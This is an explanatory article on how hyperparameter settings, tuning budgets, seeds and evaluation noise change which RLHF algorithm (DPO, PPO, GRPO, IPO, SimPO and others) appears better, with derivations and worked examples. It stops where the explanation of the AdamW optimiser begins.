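# How hyperparameter choice changes comparisons between RLHF algorithms

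## Background: how RLHF algorithms work and what their settings control

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or better mannered. Researchers have developed many algorithms for this stage and keep adding more. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks seventeen. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) presents a code library with 51, including some that use no preference data.

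Each of these algorithms has hyperparameters, which are the numbers and options a researcher sets before training, unlike the weights, which are learned during training. The most familiar is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Running an algorithm requires choosing values for its hyperparameters, so an experiment compares two algorithms only at particular settings, and other settings might have produced a different winner.

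### From text predictor to trained policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RLHF papers call the model a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and write it as $\pi(y|x)$.

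Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline in three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of good example answers and yields the SFT model. In the second, the SFT model produces two responses to the same prompt and a labeller picks the better one. The labeller was originally a person and is now often another model. From many such pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, researchers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

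$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss.

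The third phase trains the policy to give more probability to responses with high scores. The algorithms differ in this phase, and some do not use a reward model.

### The shared objective and its exact solution

Most of the algorithms start from one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

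Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The regularisation weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) adds that the text loses coherence without it.

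This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the proof line by line. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns maximising it into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward term into the denominator of the logarithm gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

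If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward one about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Although the solution $\pi^*$ is known, it cannot be computed directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to add up. Algorithms therefore approach $\pi^*$ in small steps on limited data, and training generally stops short of it. Where it stops depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the other settings.

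### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around $Z(x)$ with some algebra. The first step is to take the logarithm of the exact solution and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Next, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels:

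$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Finally, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its weights), and choose the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. That amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

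The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plays the part of the reward, and papers call it the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss, which determines each update, makes the mechanism easier to see:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

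Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. The procedure needs only the stored pairs and the reference policy's probabilities for their responses, without a separate reward model or new samples.

### Algorithms that sample from the current policy

Online algorithms train on responses the current policy has just produced, while offline algorithms train on a fixed set collected beforehand. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are online, as is best-of-n cloning in its usual form.

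REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest. It samples a response, scores it, and changes the response's probability in proportion to the score. The version with a baseline first subtracts a typical score $b$, which makes the updates less noisy without biasing them:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big], \qquad R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

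The reward $R$ includes the penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues set the baseline $b$ to the running average of past rewards. They also study a variant, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which draws $k$ responses to each prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average reward of the other $k-1$.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch of samples for several updates, and limits how far those updates can go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

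$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch and the advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better token $t$ turned out than expected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% within one batch earns nothing further. The expectation comes from a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and trains alongside the policy. In RLHF the reward model usually scores only the complete response, while the KL penalty enters the reward at every token. PPO can thus require four models in memory: policy, reference, critic and reward model.

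Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the old policy generates a group of $G$ responses, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big\}\right], \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

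Every token of a response receives the same advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, outside the reward, so dividing by the standard deviation does not rescale it. The per-token estimate $\mathrm{KL}_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, is never negative.

Best-of-n cloning draws $n$ responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains on it as if it were a human-written example:

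$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoN}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}|x), \qquad y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi_\theta} r(x,y_i)$$

RAFT, the version that Ahmadian and colleagues test, can rank answers by the penalised reward $R$ instead of $r$, which is how $\beta$ affects it. Plain best-of-n, by contrast, generates $n$ answers to each query and returns the best, without training the policy.

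### Algorithms that usually train on stored pairs

DPO is normally offline, as are two of its best-known relatives. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, swaps DPO's logistic loss for a squared one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^{2}\Big]$$

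where $h_\theta(x,y)$ is short for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, whereas IPO's is lowest when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$. The motive, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), was a worry that DPO restrains the policy too little and can drive it towards always giving the same answer. IPO's objective also replaces the reward with the probability of beating a response from some fixed policy. Its exact solution has the same exponential form as before, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the optimal policy can shift the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$.

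SimPO drops the reference policy. It works with the average log-probability of a response's tokens, $\ell_\theta(x,y)$, and the loss that Li gives comes to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \ell_\theta(x,y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad \ell_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

Dividing by the number of tokens makes long and short responses comparable, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other. The symbol $\beta$ is easy to misread here. It scales the preference signal, but it cannot keep the policy close to a reference policy because the formula doesn't contain one.

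These losses are usually trained offline, but their formulas don't require it. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training. In one experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues used an intermediate approach. The starting model generated eight responses to each prompt, a ranking model picked the best and the worst, and training then used those fixed pairs. The number of responses per prompt is therefore a setting in this approach, even though the training is offline.

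### Frozen copies and when to refresh them

Several algorithms rely on a frozen copy of a network, and how often to refresh it is a setting. PPO and GRPO replace the copy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the current policy at the start of each new batch of samples. The reference policy usually stays fixed throughout training, but *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets it to the current policy at the start of each outer round. Gorbatovski and colleagues refresh the reference policy during DPO and IPO training, either by blending a fraction $\alpha$ of the policy's weights into it at every step (a soft update) or by copying the whole policy every $\tau$ steps (a hard update).

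Deep Q-networks (DQN), an older method that Spangher and colleagues include, depend on a frozen copy more directly. A network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward of adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$. With no discounting of later rewards, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DQN}} = \Big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \big[r + \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')\big]\Big)^{2}$$

where $s'$ is the text after the new token. The target network $Q_{\text{target}}$ is an earlier copy of $Q_\theta$, refreshed at a fixed interval, so that the network is not chasing a value that moves with every update.

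### Configurations, sweeps, seeds and win rates

A configuration is one choice of values for all of an algorithm's hyperparameters. For GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a $\beta$ of 0.04, 64 responses per question, a training batch of 1,024 and one policy update per round of sampling. The search space is the set of configurations that researchers are willing to try, and a sweep is the set of training runs they make to find a good one. Rafailov and colleagues made a sweep of 22 runs across several algorithms, varying how tightly each algorithm constrained the policy. They tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO, and KL divergence targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO.

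A grid sweep lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Three values for each of three hyperparameters make 27 configurations, and a fourth hyperparameter with three values brings the total to 81. Random search draws each configuration at random from ranges chosen in advance and stops after a set number of runs. Twenty-seven random draws from a continuous range would normally test 27 different learning rates, while the grid tests three. An algorithm's tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, that a study uses to tune it.

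Two runs of the same configuration can end differently because chance affects the order of the training data and the responses that the policy samples. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices. Repeating a run with several seeds measures the variation due to chance, but only if the code that makes the random choices uses the seed. Li later discovered that supervised runs meant to be independent were identical because the component that shuffled the data did not use the seed.

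Many studies score the finished models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers the model's response to an alternative. Rafailov and colleagues compared their models' summaries with human-written ones, while Spangher and colleagues compared each trained model with the SFT model it started from. The win rates in these two studies therefore measure different things.

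The table lists the settings of each algorithm in its usual form. PPO has the most because it must train a critic, estimate advantages and control repeated updates on the same batch.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | Regularisation weight | Sample count per prompt | Target or reference update | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | Yes | $\beta$, in the reward | One is enough; RLOO needs at least two | Reference usually fixed | Type of baseline, sampling temperature |
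| PPO | Yes | $\beta$, in the reward | One is enough | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ refreshed with each batch; reference usually fixed | Clipping range $\epsilon$, advantage-estimation weight $\lambda$, discount factor, value-loss and entropy coefficients, passes per batch, minibatch size, sampling temperature |
| GRPO | Yes | $\beta$, in the objective | Group size $G$, at least two | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ refreshed with each batch; reference reset in the iterative version | Clipping range $\epsilon$, updates per batch, sampling temperature |
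| Best-of-n cloning | Yes | Optional, through the ranking | $n$, at least two | None required | Sampling temperature |
| DQN | Yes | $\beta$, in the reward, as Spangher and colleagues run it | Not a defining setting | Target network refreshed every set number of steps | Discount factor |
| DPO | Yes | $\beta$, in the loss | None with stored pairs | Reference usually fixed; soft or hard updates optional | None in the basic form |
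| IPO | Yes | $\beta$, as the target gap $1/(2\beta)$ | None with stored pairs | Reference usually fixed; soft or hard updates optional | None in the basic form |
| SimPO | Yes | None; its $\beta$ scales the preference signal | None with stored pairs | No reference policy | Signal scale $\beta$, margin $\gamma$ |

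## What it means to say that one algorithm is better

Researchers mostly want to make claims about algorithms, but their experiments compare algorithms run with particular hyperparameter values. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm "fully specified" once all its hyperparameters have values. They compare a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies of rat, and the algorithm without those values to the species.

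### A score as a function of the configuration, plus luck

Let $c$ be a configuration of algorithm A. The score of one run is

$$S_A(c) = \mu_A(c) + \eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_A(c)$ is the average score that $c$ would earn over infinitely many repetitions of training and evaluation. $\eta$ is the random variation from the training run, which changes with the seed. $\varepsilon$ is the random variation from the evaluation, which depends on which prompts were in the test, which answers the model gave, and how the judge decided close calls. Both terms average zero. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) similarly treats performance as a function of algorithm, environment, hyperparameters and seed. In RLHF, the environment corresponds to the base model, the data and the judge, which stay fixed in what follows.

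The functions $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ give the performance of algorithms A and B at each hyperparameter configuration. If every configuration of A beat every configuration of B, A would clearly be better. Usually the ranges of the two functions overlap, so which algorithm is better depends on which configurations the comparison uses.

### Four claims and one example

Suppose A and B each have one hyperparameter, the learning rate, and only five values are worth considering. The win rates below are invented and contain no noise, so they are values of $\mu$.

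| | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 | Rate 4 | Rate 5 | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 70 | 52 | 40 | 70 | 53.4 |
| B | 58 | 62 | 64 | 63 | 57 | 64 | 60.8 |

"A is better than B" could mean any of four things here.

| Claim | In symbols | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Better at default settings | $\mu_A(c_A^0) > \mu_B(c_B^0)$, where $c^0$ is the default | A if both default to rate 3; B if they share any other rate |
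| Better when perfectly tuned | $\max_c \mu_A(c) > \max_c \mu_B(c)$ | A, by 6 points |
| Better after $k$ trials | $\mathbb{E}[\mu_A(\hat c_k)] > \mathbb{E}[\mu_B(\hat c_k)]$, where $\hat c_k$ is the winner of a $k$-trial search | B for one or two trials, A from three on |
| Better on average over plausible settings | $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_A}[\mu_A(c)] > \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_B}[\mu_B(c)]$, where $P$ says which settings are plausible | B, by 7.4 points |

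The claim about $k$ trials takes a little arithmetic. Say a researcher tries $k$ of the five rates, picked at random without repeats, and keeps the best. Averaging over all the possible picks gives:

| Rates tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best, on average | 53.4 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| B's best, on average | 60.8 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 64.0 |

With one trial the search is a single draw, so the result equals the plain average, and with five it equals the peak. With three trials the algorithms are almost level on average, but no single sweep of three rates would show a near tie. Trying rates 1, 3 and 5 puts A ahead by 70 to 64, while trying rates 1, 2 and 4 puts B ahead by 63 to 55. Of the ten possible sweeps of three rates, six include rate 3 and put A ahead by 6 points, and four omit it and put B ahead by 7 to 11. Two groups could therefore each run one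 of these sweeps, tune both algorithms equally, report everything honestly and publish opposite conclusions.

The same reversal occurs with real models. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) reports that Dodge and colleagues, in *Show Your Work* (2019), found that a small tuning budget can make a smaller model look better than a bigger one, and a larger budget can reverse the order. Dodge and colleagues also give a way to estimate the whole curve of performance against tuning budget from one random search.

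The average is the hardest of the four to pin down, because someone has to decide which settings are plausible. If we know from experience that rates 1 and 5 are implausible and exclude them, A's average rises to 59 and B's to 63, so B's lead shrinks from 7.4 points to 4. With a narrow enough $P$ centred on rate 3, A would have the higher average. A claim about averages therefore needs a stated distribution of settings, just as a claim about $k$ trials needs a stated $k$ and search method.

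### Who needs which claim

A practitioner who can do only one training run can't use A's peak of 70 without knowing in advance which settings produce it. They need the claim about defaults or, if nobody has published a sensible default for a similar model and dataset, the claim about averages. Patterson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that controls the cooling of a data centre, where testing even a handful of settings on the live system may be unrealistic.

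Default hyperparameters deserve some suspicion because they usually come from tuning on another task. Patterson and colleagues compared a supposedly new algorithm with a freely available DQN on LunarLander, a simulated landing problem. DQN's default settings suited a different environment, and the new algorithm looked far superior. When they retuned DQN for LunarLander, its performance improved greatly. The first comparison fairly showed how the two pieces of software performed as downloaded, but it was a poor comparison of the algorithms.

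A laboratory that can run thousands of configurations cares about the perfectly tuned score because it has a decent chance of getting close to it. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) object to using that score as the general measure of merit. They criticize "tune-and-report", in which researchers tune an algorithm and then publish only the best configuration's results, leaving out the tuning effort. As an extreme case, they describe an algorithm that lists every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would then do all the learning, but the algorithm would look optimal once the right weights were found. Jordan and colleagues prefer to ask which algorithms do well with little or no tuning for each task. In their own experiments, they draw hyperparameters at random from a stated distribution, so they compare algorithms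 by their average performance over that distribution.

That objection seems right for most readers, but not for the laboratory, which has already decided to do the tuning. Most research groups do more than one run but fewer than thousands, so they need the claim about $k$ trials, with $k$ close to the number they run.

A scientist who wants to know how the algorithms work needs the functions themselves, or as much of them as the compute allows. In the example, it is useful to learn that A has a narrow peak and B a broad plateau, and then to find out why. Adkins and colleagues measure one aspect of this. They take an algorithm's average score when tuned separately for each environment and subtract its average score at the best single setting for all the environments. In a study of over 4.3 million runs on simulated robots, they compared versions of PPO that rescale its inputs, advantages or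 value targets in different ways. The versions that raised PPO's tuned score also made it depend more on tuning for each environment. Such a change could be an improvement for a laboratory but might not be for someone with one run.

### The best of several noisy runs looks better than it is

So far the scores have had no noise, but in real sweeps they do. A sweep picks the configuration with the highest observed score, which is due partly to a good configuration and partly to good luck. In expectation, that score is at least as high as the true score of the best configuration, and it is strictly higher whenever luck can change which configuration scores highest. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias.

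The size of the effect is easy to work out for win rates. If a model truly wins half the time, its measured win rate on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n}$. With 200 prompts that comes to about 3.5 percentage points. Now take $k$ configurations that are all equally good, evaluate each with independent noise of that size, and keep the top one. The expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution is about 0.85 for $k=3$, 1.49 for $k=9$ and 2.00 for $k=27$. Multiply by 3.5:

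| Equally good configurations tried | 3 | 9 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overstatement of the winner's win rate | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |

An algorithm with 27 trials therefore appears about 4 points better than an equally good one with 3 trials. This usually puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because researchers tend to spend far more time on their own method. PPO also tends to get more trials than basic DPO because it has more settings. More trials do find better configurations, but a single sweep table doesn't separate this real gain from the illusory one.

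The bias can differ even when both algorithms get the same number of trials. Suppose every score in the example with five learning rates has 3.5 points of noise. A's best rate scores 15 points above its next best, so noise rarely changes which rate wins, and A's reported best stays at about 70. B has three rates within 2 points of each other, and the sweep selects whichever has the highest noisy score. B's reported best therefore averages about 66, though none of its rates has a true score above 64. The bias favours the algorithm with the flatter peak, and here it shrinks A's lead from 6 points to 4.

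The table above somewhat overstates the problem, because configurations in a sweep are normally evaluated on the same prompts. An easy set of prompts tends to raise every configuration's score, and a shared increase doesn't change which one ranks first. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models on standard benchmarks and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions is about equal to the variance of one model's score. If the noise were independent, the variance of the difference would be twice as large, so the rule implies a correlation of about one half. With that correlation, the overstatements in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, which reduces them to about 2, 4 and 5 points. Wang's measurements come mostly from tests with right and wrong answers, so the correlation for judged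 win rates may differ.

Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts in their benchmark, based on a power calculation that gave an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the usual 5% significance threshold, that chance applies to a win rate about 10 points away from 50%. Good algorithms usually differ by less, and those smaller differences mostly go undetected. Spangher and colleagues also estimated that their judge was 70% accurate. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, a model with a true win rate of 60% would have a measured win rate of 54%, while the standard error would still be 3.5 points. They filtered the runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, before comparing win rates, so selection bias mainly affects those two scores rather than the win rates.

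Public leaderboards show the same mechanism at a larger scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap is unsurprising when each score has an uncertainty of about 20 points, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without having a better model. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation the researchers ran, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's owner could test several variants and publish the best, while the stronger family had one entry.

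### Does the bias change rankings?

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) treats overtuning as a form of overfitting, in which the search fits quirks of the validation score as a model can fit quirks of its training data. The best recent evidence on how much harm this does is fairly reassuring.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on small image and language classification tasks. In each repetition they drew 30 random configurations and picked the best one twice, once by its score on a validation set and once by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set gave a statistically significant gain in test accuracy on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and network that they present first, the gain was smaller than the ordinary spread between repetitions.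 On the image set CIFAR-10, both methods of selection gave the same test score in 48% of repetitions, nearly always because they had picked the same configuration. Tuning every model on the test set barely changed the models' ranking.

The last result fits the arithmetic above. A bias that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that raises some scores more than others can change it. Fregonara and colleagues likewise note that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data benefits the first. They also gave every model the same 30 trials, whereas the number of trials often differs between algorithms in published RLHF comparisons. The effect of tuning on the test set was largest, relative to the spread, on a paraphrase task with 4,076 examples in total, compared with 60,000 for CIFAR-10. Two hundred prompts is a small test by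 either standard, so the effect in RLHF is probably towards the upper end of what they saw.

### What a fresh evaluation removes

Evaluating the winning model again deals with $\varepsilon$, provided the prompts are new. Wang separates the noise from sampling answers to a given question from the noise in the choice of questions. A second run on the same 200 prompts samples new answers, but if those prompts happened to suit the model, they still do. Using more prompts also helps. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes an evaluation that ranked systems differently when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

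Evaluating the winning model again does not remove $\eta$, the effect of luck in training. If the winning run got lucky, the model is better than its configuration would typically produce, and it will keep scoring well on new prompts. This luck benefits anyone who deploys that model, but anyone who uses its score to recommend the configuration or the algorithm will overstate how good it is.

Suppose training and evaluation each add random variation with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The combined standard deviation is about 5 points, so the best of 27 equally good configurations will look about 10 points better than it is. Evaluating that configuration again on new prompts removes about 5 of those points, but removing the other 5 requires retraining it with new seeds.

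The size of training luck varies a good deal in practice. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares a new preference-optimisation method, GAPO, with SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, using three training seeds for each. On AlpacaEval 2, a test with a language model as judge, the win rates were 38.2 for GAPO and 33.8 for SimPO. The standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.4 points, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. GAPO won on all three seeds. The paper separately reports the result from another seed, used while developing the method, which keeps any luck that guided the design choices out of the average. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the spread between runs was roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote.

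A tuner can quickly find settings that do well only because of a lucky random seed. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes a case in which an automatic tuner adjusted the parameters of a program that solves logic problems. The tuner worked on a single problem, so luck in the choice of problems could not affect the result. When it tried each configuration with just one fixed seed, it soon found settings that did extremely well on that seed, but their advantage did not carry over to other seeds.

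Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend, as a reasonable starting point, running the sweep, then training the winning configuration again with new seeds and reporting only the new runs. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen configuration, but the sweep may still have chosen badly. If each configuration gets ten runs in the sweep and the winner gets a hundred new ones, the final error bar will be narrow, but the winner may have won by luck. The reported score then tends to fall below the best the algorithm could do, and the error bar doesn't include the uncertainty about which configuration is best. The method also works only if new seeds change the run. In Li's supervised runs they didn't, and the runs were identical.

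Few people do this because it takes so many runs. If single runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a true 5-point difference between two fully specified algorithms takes about 16 runs of each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. A 3-point difference takes 44 runs of each, and a 2-point difference takes 99.

### A three-seed finding that ten seeds did not support

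Researchers also base claims about hyperparameter sensitivity on small sweeps, and Yu (2026) went back to check one such claim in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*. Yu's method learns only from comparisons. It starts several attempts at a task from the same state and credits an action according to how many of the other attempts did worse from that moment on. The experiments use small networks on classic control problems, so the results aren't direct evidence about language models.

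An early sweep with three seeds had suggested that the comparison method was the least sensitive of those tested. Yu then pre-registered a larger test, which means writing down the analysis, the decision rule and the predictions before the runs. Yu predicted that the comparison method would be more robust than PPO on two tasks, LunarLander and Acrobot, where the policy has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. The grid had three learning rates ($10^{-4}$, $3\times10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$) and three numbers of passes over each batch (4, 10 and 20), with ten seeds for each of the nine settings. The measure was the share of the best setting's gain that survives at the worst setting:

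$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\min} - R_0}{\text{AUC}_{\max} - R_0}$$

Retention is $(\min \text{AUC} - R_0) / (\max \text{AUC} - R_0)$, where AUC is the average return over training, the minimum and maximum are taken over the nine settings, and $R_0$ is the score of a random policy. A retention of 1 means that every setting gives the same AUC. On LunarLander, PPO's AUC ranged from −1 to 149. The published figures imply an $R_0$ of about −177, so PPO's retention was 176/326, or 0.54.

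The comparison method retained 0.89 on LunarLander, far more than PPO, but on Acrobot it retained 0.74 and PPO retained 0.92. A version of GRPO that used ordinary numerical rewards retained 0.86 on LunarLander and 0.83 on Acrobot. Yu found no difference between this version and the comparison method on either task, and dropped the claim.

The nine published scores are also enough to check all four meanings of "better" on real data. The rows for three random settings and for the average are calculated from those scores.

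| | LunarLander: PPO | LunarLander: comparisons | Acrobot: PPO | Acrobot: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting ($3\times10^{-4}$, 10 passes) | 114 | 155 | −177 | −207 |
| Best of the nine settings | 149 | 155 | −161 | −204 |
| Best of three random settings, on average | 137 | 153 | −167 | −216 |
| Average of the nine settings | 98 | 145 | −176 | −233 |
| Retention | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

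Within each task, the same method wins in every row, but the margin varies a lot. On LunarLander, the comparison method leads by 41 points at the default setting and by 6 when both methods use their best setting. Someone who compared only defaults would report a large improvement over PPO, but a nine-setting sweep would remove most of it.

Three seeds could mislead because retention depends on the highest and lowest of nine noisy averages. Noise pushes the highest up and the lowest down, so a method with erratic runs looks more sensitive than it is. Acrobot produces erratic runs. In another of Yu's Acrobot experiments, one of the comparison method's ten runs ended below −400, while the other nine must have averaged around −90. A failure like that lowers a ten-seed average by about 40 points and a three-seed average by well over 100.

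Retention also depends on the range of values in the grid, and using ten seeds does not fix this. PPO's worst LunarLander score came at the lowest learning rate with the fewest passes, and its best at the highest learning rate with the most passes. Because the best score is at the edge of the grid, the whole grid may be too low for PPO. Leaving out the lowest learning rate raises PPO's retention from 0.54 to 0.72, while the comparison method's stays at 0.89.

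## The learning rate

One learning rate on Yu's grid accounted for a good part of PPO's apparent sensitivity on LunarLander. Fine-tuning a language model can be far more sensitive to the learning rate, partly because of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Most of the experiments below use AdamW or its close relative Adam.

### From gradient to weight change

At each step, AdamW takes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss for every weight $\theta$ and updates two running averages:

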